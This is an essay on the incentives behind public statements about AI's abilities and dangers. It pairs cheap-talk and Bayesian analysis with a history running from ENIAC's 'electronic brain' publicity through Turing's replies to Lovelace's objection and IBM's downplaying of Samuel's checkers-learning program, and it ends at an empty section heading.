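# Incentives behind public statements about what AI can do and how dangerous it is

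## Who speaks about AI, to whom, and what they stand to gain

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that take intelligence in people. Most of what the public hears about it comes from speakers with a stake in it, including companies that sell AI, researchers who need grants, armed forces that want weapons and budgets, and politicians who want votes. Since the 1940s, all of these groups have both exaggerated and played down what machines can do. An incentive here is anything a speaker gains or loses by making a statement, such as sales, investment, contracts, votes, a job or legal liability.

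What companies say about AI can depend on their audience. Around 1960 IBM, then the leading computer maker, ran a sales campaign that presented the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an essay from Taiwan's National Chengchi University, quotes this description from Pamela McCorduck, an early historian of AI. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Computers improved enormously between the two statements, which surely accounts for much of the difference, but the audiences also differed. IBM's sales executives feared that customers would refuse to buy a machine that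 seemed to think, while Anthropic's lawyers were writing for people who could sue if the company left out a danger.

Hype is publicity that claims more for a technology than the evidence supports. Downplaying is describing a machine's abilities or dangers as smaller than the speaker has reason to think they are. An enthusiast can hype a product sincerely, but downplaying requires a speaker who has reason to know better, so it is much harder for outsiders to prove.

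### What each audience can give

People can combine claims about AI's ability and its danger in any way. Sellers usually promise great ability and little danger, but IBM denied both in its slogan and Anthropic affirmed both in its filing. Others have long warned that machines are dangerous because they are stupid. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck interviewed for *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), thought computer intelligence too shallow to trust with social or military decisions.

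A company speaking to seven kinds of audience can expect roughly these returns:

| Audience | Claiming more ability | Claiming less ability | Claiming more danger | Claiming less danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Sales and higher prices | Calmer buyers, fewer complaints when the product fails | A name for power and for care | Quicker purchases, fewer demands for guarantees |
| Investors | A higher share price | Fewer lawsuits over broken promises | Fewer lawsuits over undisclosed risks | A higher valuation |
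| Regulators | Subsidies and political support | Exemption from rules for powerful systems | A hand in writing the rules, which may burden rivals more | Lighter rules, or none |
| Armed forces | Contracts and research money | Room to miss a deadline | Money for a race against a rival power, or grounds to refuse some uses | Fewer limits on deployment |
| Recruits | Applicants who want to work on the most advanced systems | Applicants tired of hype | Applicants who want to make AI safe | Applicants who would avoid dangerous work |
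| Workers | A stronger hand in wage talks | Cooperation with new machines | A case for keeping trained staff in charge | Less resistance |
| The public | Attention and prestige | Less fear for jobs | Attention and credit for candour | Consent to new products and data centres |

Most of these gains come with a loss, often with a different audience. George Johnson's book *Machinery of the Mind* describes a brochure offered by the sellers of a program called TIMM at a 1984 AI convention in Austin, Texas. It announced "We've built a better brain" and promised that "expert systems don't get sick, resign, or take early retirement". (Expert systems were programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists.) The line about retirement would appeal to an employer but threaten a clerk. IBM, Xerox and Digital Equipment Corporation made more cautious claims at the same event, perhaps because they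 had established customers and reputations to protect. IBM had also long tried to calm office workers. The historian Ensmenger (2010) treats its part in the film comedy *Desk Set*, which presents the fear of replacement by a machine as naive, as part of a publicity effort that began in the early 1950s.

Armed forces pay for capable systems, and a supplier that emphasizes danger may lose their business. According to Nolan, after Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using them. The same caution can attract recruits. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, a little-known website.

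A company therefore has reasons to tell different audiences different things, and it can often do so without lying outright. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), McCorduck recalls that around 1981 IBM ran full-page advertisements assuring the public that computers were big dumb machines that could never think. In April 1983 Ralph Gomory, IBM's senior vice-president for science and research, told McCorduck, a critic of the company, at a party that IBM had done "excellent work" on robotics and speech recognition. Weeks earlier a legislative assistant in Washington had told her that IBM would support large government spending on new computers provided nobody called them AI machines. The assistant's claim is hearsay from one unnamed person, but it is plausible that IBM described its work differently to each audience.

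But audiences also hear what speakers tell other audiences, which limits the practice. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a speaker who addresses two audiences at once can sometimes be credible even if neither would believe the speaker in private, because a lie that would help with one audience would hurt with the other. Public fear of AI, which the companies' own warnings help to feed, has become a concern for shareholders in this way. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, anonymous sources told CNBC that they expected the company to list public hostility as a key risk, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*.

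### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no extra penalty when it is false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such talk can still be informative if the speaker and listener want roughly similar things.

Suppose a new model's danger is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the developer knows the value but the regulator does not. The regulator wants precautions that match the danger exactly. The developer wants them 0.1 higher, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, since the developer would always add a little, but it can trust a vaguer message. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", with the line between them at 0.3. The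 regulator then sets precautions at the middle of the range it hears, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 0.3 it does better with "low" and above 0.3 with "high", so it tells the truth even without a penalty for lying. As the two sides' interests move further apart, the message becomes less informative, and once the gap reaches 0.25 the regulator can learn nothing from what the developer says.

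A costly signal is a statement or act that would be too expensive for a speaker who did not believe it. Michael Spence set out the standard version of the idea in a 1973 study of why employers consider education. Suppose convincing the listener is worth B to the speaker. If the act costs a believer less than B and an unbeliever more, only believers gain by doing it. A company that withholds a profitable model as too dangerous comes close to sending a costly signal. If it privately thought the model was safe, it would be giving up revenue needlessly, unless the publicity made up for what it lost by delaying.

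Resignations can work similarly. In September 2026 Coxon left Anthropic after four months and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X, and members of both parties in Congress called for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had issued similar warnings for years with less effect. Axios attributed the difference to tone and timing, but Coxon had also given up a job, which Amodei had not. Still, a person who resigns can gain fame by it, and giving up a job shows at most that the speaker is sincere, not that the warning is correct.

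Legal liability also makes false statements expensive. Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, including risk factors that warn investors of what could harm the company. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the filing misstates or omits a material fact, and the company is liable even for an innocent mistake. According to The State of AI, Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk for five years with little risk to itself, and doing so helped set it apart from its competitors, whereas a prospectus commits management to a legal account of what could go wrong.

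Legal liability pushes companies to list too many risks rather than too few. Shareholders sue over risks that a company left out, but they seldom have grounds to sue because it listed too many, and a long list helps its lawyers defend it later. An S-1 is therefore good evidence that the company is not hiding a risk it knows about, but much weaker evidence that any particular risk is large. By contrast, the law punishes exaggerated promises of future profit, which sellers are tempted to make. Danger also doesn't always make the shares less attractive. Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) that Anthropic's founders, in a letter to prospective shareholders in the company's S-1, presented helping the world to avoid AI's dangers as a large part of its purpose.

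### How far a warning should move a listener

We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to calculate how much a motive matters. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new models are dangerous and 800 are safe, so a given model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before anyone speaks. The developer warns about 90% of the dangerous models, or 180 of them.

Now suppose that warnings also bring the developer publicity, so it issues warnings for 60% of the 800 safe models too. That adds 480 false alarms. Now 180 of the 660 warnings are correct, and a listener who hears one should put the probability of danger at about 27%. A developer with less to gain from alarm might issue warnings for only 5% of the safe models, or 40 of them. Then 180 of its 220 warnings are correct, and a listener who hears the same warning from this developer should put the probability at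 about 82%.

How much a warning should change the listener's estimate depends on how often the speaker warns when the danger is real, divided by how often the speaker warns when it is not. The listener multiplies the prior odds, here 1 to 4, by that ratio, which is 1.5 for the publicity-seeker (90 divided by 60) and 18 for the other developer (90 divided by 5). A motive to warn pulls the ratio down towards 1, where a warning gives the listener no information and the probability stays at 20%. The probability would fall below 20% only if the developer warned more often about safe models than about dangerous ones, and a desire for attention gives it no reason to do that.

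The same arithmetic applies to a company that profits from reassurance. Suppose it warns about only 30% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If it says nothing, the listener should lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 16%, because the company usually stays silent even when a model is dangerous. If it warns, against its own interest, the listener should raise the estimate from 20% to 60%.

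Nobody can look up these percentages. People who dismiss a company's warning as marketing and people who take it seriously may disagree only about how often the company would have said the same thing about a harmless product. It is also easy to count one warning several times, because three statements from executives who share an employer and a press office may deserve little more weight than one.

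### Keeping motive and truth apart

Accusing an opponent of having a motive is easy, because nearly everyone who knows much about AI has one. In 1983 McCorduck and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum published *The Fifth Generation*, about Japan's drive to build intelligent computers. McCorduck recalls that some researchers accused the pair of writing it only to increase Feigenbaum's research budget. Even if that had been their motive, it would not have shown that the book was wrong about Japanese computing.

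Readers also cannot settle a dispute by looking at motives when both sides have them. Arthur Samuel, a consultant to IBM's director of research, told Burck in 1964 that a machine could do nothing until people had shown it how, a view that suited his employer's sales force. But Samuel also knew the subject well, having written a checkers program that consistently beat him. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, whose young field stood to gain from high hopes, still stood by his 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The outcome eventually counted against Simon, because no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997.

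Speakers with the strongest motives are often also the best informed. Axios notes that the large AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they often warn of progress that nobody outside can check. Dismissing their testimony because they profit from it would mean losing much of the evidence. Listeners may also have to act before the speakers' motives are clear. In a 2026 letter, the British politician Darren Jones called for governments to step in whether the talk was of "the end of humanity" or of "marketing hype", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

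Five questions help in weighing any particular statement:

1. Who was the audience?
2. What was at stake for the speaker?
3. What did insiders know at the time?
4. Did the message change when the incentive changed?
5. What happened afterwards?

Knowing who is speaking and to whom gives some idea of how often the speaker would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. Internal reports, memoirs and court records can show what insiders knew, though usually years late. The closest thing to an experiment is comparing what a speaker says before and after their incentives change. If a company describes its product one way to customers and another way under threat of a lawsuit, the setting influenced at least one of the descriptions. A claim made at a conference and later repeated in a sworn statement deserves more trust than it did before.

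Later events sometimes settle whether a claim was right, as they did with Simon's ten-year prediction, but many claims can't be tested this way. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Survival is the more likely outcome on those figures, so it wouldn't show that they were wrong. A warning may also prompt the precautions that keep it from coming true, and it then looks like a false alarm.

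## "Electronic brains" and the reply that computers only follow orders, 1946–1955

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, for the US Army between 1943 and 1945. The Army wanted it to calculate firing tables, which told gunners how to aim, but it was finished too late for the war. In February 1946 the Army and the university put it on show. About fifty leading scientists ate lobster bisque and filet mignon, heard half a dozen speeches and then went to see what Time's *Science* called "the latest and greatest mechanical brain".

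### What the Army claimed for ENIAC

In its main press release, the War Department (1946) called ENIAC a "mathematical robot" and said it computed 1,000 times faster than the most advanced general-purpose calculating machine before it. The department's boldest promise was that machines like this would make accurate long-range weather forecasts possible and could work out the weather at any spot in an area almost instantly.

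But the same release said that ENIAC "cannot do creative thinking" and that engineers and mathematicians were needed more than ever. The War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), a second release for the same day, explained why. A scientist had to write down the equations for a problem, break them into additions, multiplications and other simple steps, and set the machine's switches and connections, which left ENIAC only the tedious work of carrying out the steps in order.

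Newspaper headlines mostly portrayed the computer as a thinking machine. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, examined 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin announced that a "30-Ton Electronic Brain" thought faster than Einstein, and other papers wrote of a "wonder brain" and a "magic brain". The New York Times ran a more sober headline, "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering", and some of the papers with excited headlines printed the Army's disclaimer further down. The clippings came from the records of a lawsuit between two computer companies, so they can't show how common the excited headlines were.

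Newspapers could exaggerate official claims about a computer's speed. According to the War Department, ENIAC's first problem would have taken a trained person 100 years, and the machine's operators finished it in two weeks. Only two hours of that was electronic computing, and the rest was spent checking results and on details of operation. The New York Herald Tribune reported in its headline that the 100-year problem was done "in 2 Hours", which made the work seem 168 times faster than it was. The press also didn't know what the problem was. Martin identifies it as a secret calculation for the hydrogen bomb that revealed flaws in the proposed design, so the Army was withholding its best evidence of the machine's usefulness.

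The Army and the university stood to gain from a dramatic press event. Martin notes that Vannevar Bush, Howard Aiken and George Stibitz, all prominent builders of calculating machines, had thought ENIAC a waste of government money. The event would answer them and help win public money for EDVAC, the university's next computer. Martin cites no memo in which the organizers said so, but the inference is reasonable. ENIAC's inventors, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, also had a commercial interest, since they left the university within weeks to start a computer company. Eckert told reporters that "the old era is going out", according to Press' *Mathematical Marvel* (1946), a report in a New Zealand newspaper.

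Yet Mauchly tried to correct the publicity. In October 1946, when he already had computers to sell, he answered a school pupil's letter by explaining that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". The weather promise was partly right. In 1950 a team used ENIAC to make the first computer forecasts, but a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. Useful forecasts several days ahead took decades more, and the atmosphere's chaotic behaviour still prevents detailed forecasts beyond about two weeks.

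Journalists and computing pioneers share responsibility for the word "brain". Infostory's *The Undaunted Ambition of American Entrepreneurs and Inventors* (2018) recounts the argument of the historians Thomas Haigh, Mark Priestley and Crispin Rope that many computing pioneers thought of their machines as artificial brains. John von Neumann, the mathematician who wrote the first description of EDVAC's design, compared its parts to the neurons of higher animals. Edmund Berkeley's book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949) argued that a machine can calculate, conclude and choose, and can therefore think.

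### Mountbatten's speech and Hartree's letter

Britain had its own round of publicity that autumn. Admiral Lord Mountbatten, a radio specialist and the president of a society of British radio engineers, told its anniversary dinner that an "electronic brain" would greatly extend the human one. Press' *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946) reported the speech in New Zealand. Mountbatten said that machines then being designed would exercise choice and judgment, that one might even play chess, and that the reference library of the future would be a memory machine the size of a large desk. He spoke of a "revolution of the mind" and scolded scientists for refusing responsibility for the effects of their inventions. He had no computer to sell, though the speech flattered the profession he was addressing. His predictions have held up well, since computers were playing chess by the end of the 1950s and a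 reference library now fits in a device much smaller than a desk.

The Times ran the headline "An Electronic Brain" on 1 November. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist who had used ENIAC, wrote to protest, and the paper printed his letter on 7 November. Computers, he wrote, "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators, as Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, quotes him. (Martin connects the headline with an article on ENIAC that Hartree himself had published in *Nature*, but Mountbatten's speech, reported in the same days, seems at least as likely a cause.)

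The government was less careful. On 6 November its Department of Scientific and Industrial Research announced the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which the National Physical Laboratory was planning near London, as a "New Automatic Brain". Three days later the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, told BBC listeners that ACE would do more than the American machines and would "correspond to a rather higher level of the brain". *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), a history of such broadcasts, reports his example, which was that the machine could act differently depending on whether a result was greater than 7. ENIAC could already do that. In February the War Department had described the ability, which it called "magnitude discrimination", as essential to any automatic computer. National pride probably contributed to Darwin's comparison, and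 American papers reported that Britain would build a robot to out-think America's.

Hartree did not play down computers in general. He told the Daily Telegraph that nobody could conceive how ACE would affect civilization, and he conceded in a BBC talk that December that a machine able to choose its next step had "a limited amount of judgement". But he objected to the idea that such a machine thought, because the programmer had to work out every possible course of action beforehand. He collaborated on Cambridge's computer and had helped Manchester get money for one, so he had an interest in the field's reputation, though exaggeration might also have raised money.

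He also seems to have had a political reason. Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, attributes to him a warning in the Telegraph that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". Martin found a clipping from later that month, from an unidentified newspaper, that credits the same words to Alan Turing, the mathematician who had conceived ACE. Gonçalves's source is earlier and better identified, and the remark doesn't sound like Turing, who told the Telegraph that in perhaps 30 years people would find it as easy to ask a machine a question as to ask a man. That prediction came true, but more than forty years later than he expected.

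### Lovelace's remark in its setting

Hartree later found that Ada Lovelace had made his point a century before him. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never built. Lovelace translated an article about it from French and added long notes of her own, which were published in 1843, the year after the British government refused Babbage further money. The notes were in effect an advertisement for the engine. *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* (2003) credits the pair with seeing that such a machine could go beyond arithmetic to computing in the modern sense. Lovelace suggested, for instance, that it might compose music.

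Lovelace's famous remark comes in a passage meant to prevent "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers, as BBC's *A Point of View* quotes it. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She also warned that people tend first to overrate a new subject and then, when they find they have gone too far, to undervalue it. Later writers mostly quoted her against the first error. McCorduck reads the notes as leaving open whether the engine could think until somebody built one and tried it. That reading is hard to reconcile with Lovelace's statement that the engine could not anticipate any mathematical truth.

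Hartree quoted Lovelace in a 1949 book, apparently the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to do so. The claim that a computer can do only what it is ordered to do has been known as Lovelace's objection since Turing named it in 1950. Hartree was more cautious than many who have repeated it. He added that it might be possible to build a machine that learned, and called this a "stimulating and exciting question", but said that the machines then built or planned did not seem able to learn.

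### Turing's replies

Turing had begun to answer Hartree in February 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* lists it as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. He granted that a computer carries out its instructions and that its makers intended to treat it as a slave, giving it only jobs they had "thought out in detail", but he saw no need to keep using it that way. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he said, and he thought a machine could do so if it could alter its own instructions.

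ENIAC and ACE really did differ in how they handled instructions. ENIAC's operators set its instructions by hand, with switches and cables that the machine couldn't move itself. ACE would hold its instructions as numbers in the same memory as its data, so it could do arithmetic on them. Suppose a program plays a board game and uses a number for the value of each piece. Its programmer adds a rule that lowers the value of any piece the program relied on in a game it lost. After 1,000 games, the program has obeyed every one of the programmer's instructions, but its skill comes partly from the games, and the programmer can't predict its next move without working through all of them.

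In the same lecture Turing suggested that experts might have their own reasons to resist this. The mathematicians who wrote a computer's instructions would be its masters, but the machine could take over any of their techniques that became routine. Turing thought they might refuse to let it take their jobs, and would then make their work seem mysterious and answer any dangerous suggestion with impressive nonsense. He gave no example of anyone doing this, and in 1947 there were hardly any programmers who could have. But his remark is an early statement of the idea that the people who understand computers best may benefit from describing them as unable to work without experts.

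Turing returned to Lovelace's objection in 1950, in the paper that introduced his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He agreed with Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could learn, but said this did not show that no machine could. He argued that the Analytical Engine itself, with enough memory and speed, could have imitated any digital machine that learned. He also suggested that a person's original work might only be the growth of a seed planted by a teacher.

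He then turned to what he considered a better version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise anyone. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to reply that any surprise was a creative act of his own mind and no credit to the machine. He answered that the same would apply to a surprise from a person or a book. He thought philosophers and mathematicians wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its answers how it would respond to a number they had not tried.

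The argument about surprise proves less than the one about learning, because dice are also unpredictable. By 1952 Anthony Oettinger, a student at Cambridge, had produced a working example of learning by programming the university's computer to look for goods in imaginary shops and remember where it had found them. The computer still did only what it was instructed to do, but this no longer implied that it couldn't learn.

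Turing was an advocate in this debate. His friend Robin Gandy recalled that Turing meant the 1950 paper less as philosophy than as "propaganda", and read parts of it aloud with a smile and "sometimes with a giggle". Turing admitted in the paper that some of his comparisons were meant to produce belief and were not convincing arguments. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. No program met that standard in open conversation in 2000, but large language models did in the 2020s.

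### Why the experts denied that machines think

Most specialists publicly sided with Hartree, who told BBC listeners in 1951 that a computer follows its program "literally and blindly and without thinking". In the same series, Turing said that most scientists probably considered the phrase "mechanical brain" a newspaper stunt. But he also quoted an unnamed mathematician who had told him that people commonly say these machines are not brains, "but you and I know that they are". At least one expert, then, thought that some people in the field privately believed what they publicly denied, though a single secondhand remark can't show that many did.

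Paul Armer ran computing at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, an essay of the early 1960s, he recalled that people who built and used computers, himself included, had been quick to say that the machines did not think. He said they did this because they wanted to defend the standing of the human intellect and because they recoiled from the computer makers' extravagant publicity.

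Earlier events support him on both points. In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon, said in a lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. According to Gonçalves, a Catholic priest and the *British Medical Journal* then urged scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research. None of these critics had computers to sell. Computer makers, meanwhile, kept giving people reasons to recoil. On election night in 1952 Remington Rand, which had bought Eckert and Mauchly's company, had its UNIVAC computer predict the result on national television. The next year, Bowden wrote in the preface to *Faster than Thought*, a British book on computers, that most people must have heard the name "Electronic Brains".

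Both of Armer's causes are incentives, since a scientist whom colleagues associate with foolish headlines can lose standing. Neither is a sales motive, though IBM later used much the same denial to calm its customers. Armer was writing about ten years later, and people can misjudge why they said something. He also wanted more American research on intelligent machines and used Soviet competition to argue for it, so it suited him to treat the old denials as an emotional reaction. But he said he had reacted that way himself, which did not help his reputation.

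His best evidence comes from the Soviet Union. Armer reported the same recoil among Soviet scientists, some of whom blamed it for their country's lag in computing. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the first Soviet computers, gave much the same answer as Hartree when he addressed machine thinking in 1959, saying that machines do only what people instruct them to do. Lebedev had no nervous buyers to reassure, because the Soviet state allocated computers by plan.

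Soviet scientists did face another kind of pressure. In the early 1950s the official press denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a capitalist pseudoscience, and anyone who compared a computer to a brain risked being associated with it. Calling the computer an obedient calculator was safer. The campaign was over by 1959, but Lebedev still gave the same answer, perhaps because he believed it. When people with nothing to sell say the same thing as people with a product, the statement alone is little reason to suspect a sales motive.

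## IBM plays down its own thinking programs, 1956–1965

IBM had computers to sell, and by the late 1950s its own staff had produced some of the best evidence against Lovelace's objection. Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed the company's first large scientific computer, the IBM 701, ran a research department at IBM. He also helped organize the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College for which the mathematician John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence". According to the NCCU essay that quotes McCorduck on the "quick moron", Rochester oversaw three projects on the 701's successor, the IBM 704. Arthur Samuel was writing a program to play checkers, Alex Bernstein one to play chess, and Herbert Gelernter, a young physicist, one to prove theorems in school geometry.

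Gelernter's program worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, looking for simpler statements that would establish it and discarding any that were false in a diagram of the problem. Bernstein's program considered seven plausible moves at each turn and looked four turns ahead, two for each side, so it had 2,401 (7 × 7 × 7 × 7) final positions to compare. It took about eight minutes per move and did not play well. As late as 1964, Samuel told Burck that no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice.

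Samuel's checkers program began as a publicity scheme to raise money for a computer that had not been built. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) recalled that he and his colleagues at the University of Illinois had $110,000 to build a computer in the late 1940s and soon realized it wasn't enough. They decided to build a cheaper machine, do "something spectacular" with it and ask the trustees for more money. The plan was for Samuel to write a checkers program within months that would beat the winner of a world championship match due to be held in a nearby town. "How naive can one be?" he later wrote. Nearly two years later the computer was still only a paper design, and he took his program to IBM.

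### The shareholders and the sales force

Samuel demonstrated the program on television in 1956. According to a story in McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum's obituary of him, Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, predicted that the demonstration would raise the company's share price by 15 points, and it did. The New York Times and Scientific American also wrote about IBM's game-playing programs, and Samuel, Bernstein and Gelernter became well known.

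McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979) describes a less favorable response, in passages that NCCU quotes. IBM had let Bernstein use the first 704 because it hoped that success at chess would persuade businesspeople that computers could handle problems as hard as their own. But shareholders asked Thomas Watson Jr., who had succeeded his father, why the company was wasting money on games. Sales executives worried that customers would find the machines "psychologically threatening" and refuse to buy them. The "quick moron" campaign followed, with Lovelace's dictum as a kind of slogan.

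The shareholders thought the programs were too frivolous, while the sales executives thought customers would find them too impressive. Calling the computer a moron might reassure customers, but it gave shareholders no reason to fund more work on chess.

McCorduck based her book largely on interviews from the 1970s, well over a decade after the events. The quoted passages don't date the shareholders' meeting, name a sales executive or reproduce an advertisement. Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, which NCCU cites for Watson's loss of patience, came out 14 years after McCorduck's book and may partly depend on it. Still, the account fits IBM's efforts since the early 1950s to calm office workers, and the advertisements about big dumb machines that McCorduck remembered from about 1981.

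Samuel's recollections confirm that managers thought games a waste, but he did not mention frightened customers. He said IBM "did not take kindly" to an engineer spending company time on checkers, so he did much of the work on his own time. He had added learning to the program partly to make it respectable. He got time on the computers because the program could run for as long as anyone liked, which made it useful for testing new machines. But he was describing the early 1950s, before the television demonstration.

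IBM shared the work with other scientists. In October 1958 its research journal published "Intelligent Behavior in Problem-Solving Machines", by Gelernter and Rochester. In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, an expert player from Connecticut, and *IBM Research News*, a company publication, printed Nealey's praise for the program's endgame. If McCorduck is right, IBM was playing down this work to customers in the same few years that it was presenting it to researchers.

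Armer's complaint about the extravagant publicity of computer makers is also hard to reconcile with McCorduck's account. He ran computing at RAND, so he was the kind of customer IBM wanted to please, yet he remembered boasting. The boasts may have come mostly from the early 1950s or from other makers, or IBM may have aimed its reassurances at business buyers and not at laboratories. The two accounts can both be true, but together they make it unlikely that the whole industry made the same modest claims.

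Rozek (2014) gave a more dramatic but incorrect account in *As I See It*, a column in a trade newsletter for IBM users, claiming that news from Dartmouth frightened customers, that orders for the 701 "dried up" and that IBM then suspended its AI research. Rozek cited no source. IBM built only 19 of the 701s before replacing them with the 704, which it had announced in May 1954, two years before the workshop. The 704 sold well, with more than a hundred installed. Samuel remembered several on the test floor at once, with crews working two shifts a day, and he once ran checkers experiments on four of them for most of a night. Rozek also attributed to the workshop a prediction that Herbert Simon made in the 1960s, that machines would do any work a man can do within 20 years.

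It is less clear how the projects ended. NCCU reports that IBM suspended them, that Gelernter returned to physics, that Bernstein eventually became a psychiatrist, and that Samuel joined a competitor in Europe. The claim about Samuel is hard to reconcile with Burck, who found him still advising IBM in 1964. Writers have probably made the story neater in retelling it, and the claim that the projects stopped suddenly needs better evidence than their accounts.

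The campaign's phrase "quick moron" fairly described a computer doing a payroll, which is what most customers were buying. If the campaign was describing what computers could do in general, it was downplaying them, and IBM's researchers had reason to know that the phrase was misleading.

### How the checkers program learned

In July 1959, IBM's research journal published Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, which explained why a computer could not search every possible game. Even at three billion moves a second, the search would take about 10²¹ centuries. Samuel's program instead scored each position by measuring several features of the board, such as each side's pieces and freedom to move, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. A positive score meant that the machine had the better position.

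Suppose the program has only two adjustable features. Mobility, the number of moves open to the machine minus the number open to its opponent, has a weight of 2. Control of the centre has a weight of 4. In the current position, the sides have equal pieces, and the machine has three more moves than its opponent but is one square behind in the centre. The score is (2 × 3) + (4 × −1) = +2.

Next the program looks ahead. Suppose it has two possible moves. The opponent's replies to the first lead to positions that score +9 or +1, and the replies to the second lead to positions that score +6 or +5. The opponent will presumably pick the reply that is worse for the program, so the first move is worth +1 and the second +5. The program plays the second, even though the first could lead to the best position. Samuel's program looked at least three moves ahead, going further when captures were in prospect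 and stopping at 20.

The program now has two estimates for the same position, +2 from scoring it directly and +5 from looking ahead. Samuel treated the second as more reliable, because it takes account of captures and replies that the direct score can only guess at. The weights have therefore undervalued the position by 3. Mobility pushed the score up, so it deserves more weight, and the centre pulled it down, so it deserves less. A simple rule is to change each weight by a tenth of the error times the value of the feature:

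- Mobility: 2 + (0.1 × 3 × 3) = 2.9
- Centre: 4 + (0.1 × 3 × −1) = 3.7

The direct score is now (2.9 × 3) + (3.7 × −1) = +5, the same as the estimate from looking ahead. Samuel's actual rule was more cautious. It tracked how each feature correlated with the errors over many moves, so that one odd position would not distort the weights.

A small change in the weights can change how the program plays. Suppose it later has to choose between a position with +1 for mobility and +2 for the centre, and one with +4 for mobility and 0 for the centre. Under the old weights, the first scores 10 and the second 8. The new weights change the scores to 10.3 and 11.6, so the program chooses the second instead.

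Samuel had the program play against itself, which he found especially useful early in its learning. The program also stored positions with their scores. If a search three moves deep ended at a position it had already scored by looking three moves further, the search was in effect six moves deep. Samuel chose not to supply standard openings or other expert knowledge. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features without their proper weights. He reported that in eight or ten hours of play it could learn to play better than the person who had written it.

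Samuel's checkers program could beat him, but he conceded in his 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the improved version still could not outplay the masters.

### What the order-following slogan leaves out

IBM's slogan was right in one respect, because the 704 carried out only Samuel's instructions, including the instruction to change its own weights. Samuel also chose the program's goal, which was to have more pieces than its opponent. He pointed out that with the sign reversed, it would play "give-away" checkers, where players try to lose pieces, and would keep getting better at it. If the program had gone wrong in that way, the fault would have been Samuel's. The slogan is a useful reminder that a company shouldn't blame its computer for what the company set it to do.

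But customers could easily take the slogan to mean that somebody had decided in advance what the machine would do. In the example above, a person chose the features, the starting weights and the figure of one tenth, but nobody decided that the second position was better than the first; that preference came from the rule and the games together.

The slogan also suggests that a machine can't be better at a task than its programmer. Samuel's program showed that this is false, because he could write down a method for improving without knowing what the improved play would look like. Turing had made the same argument in 1947 about an imagined machine.

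A machine's obedience doesn't protect anyone's job either. A machine that follows orders perfectly can do a clerk's work as well as one that thinks for itself, and perhaps more cheaply. Rozek notes that the slogan did not stop computers from displacing millions of workers. But managers signed IBM's contracts, and they found an obedient machine attractive.

### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

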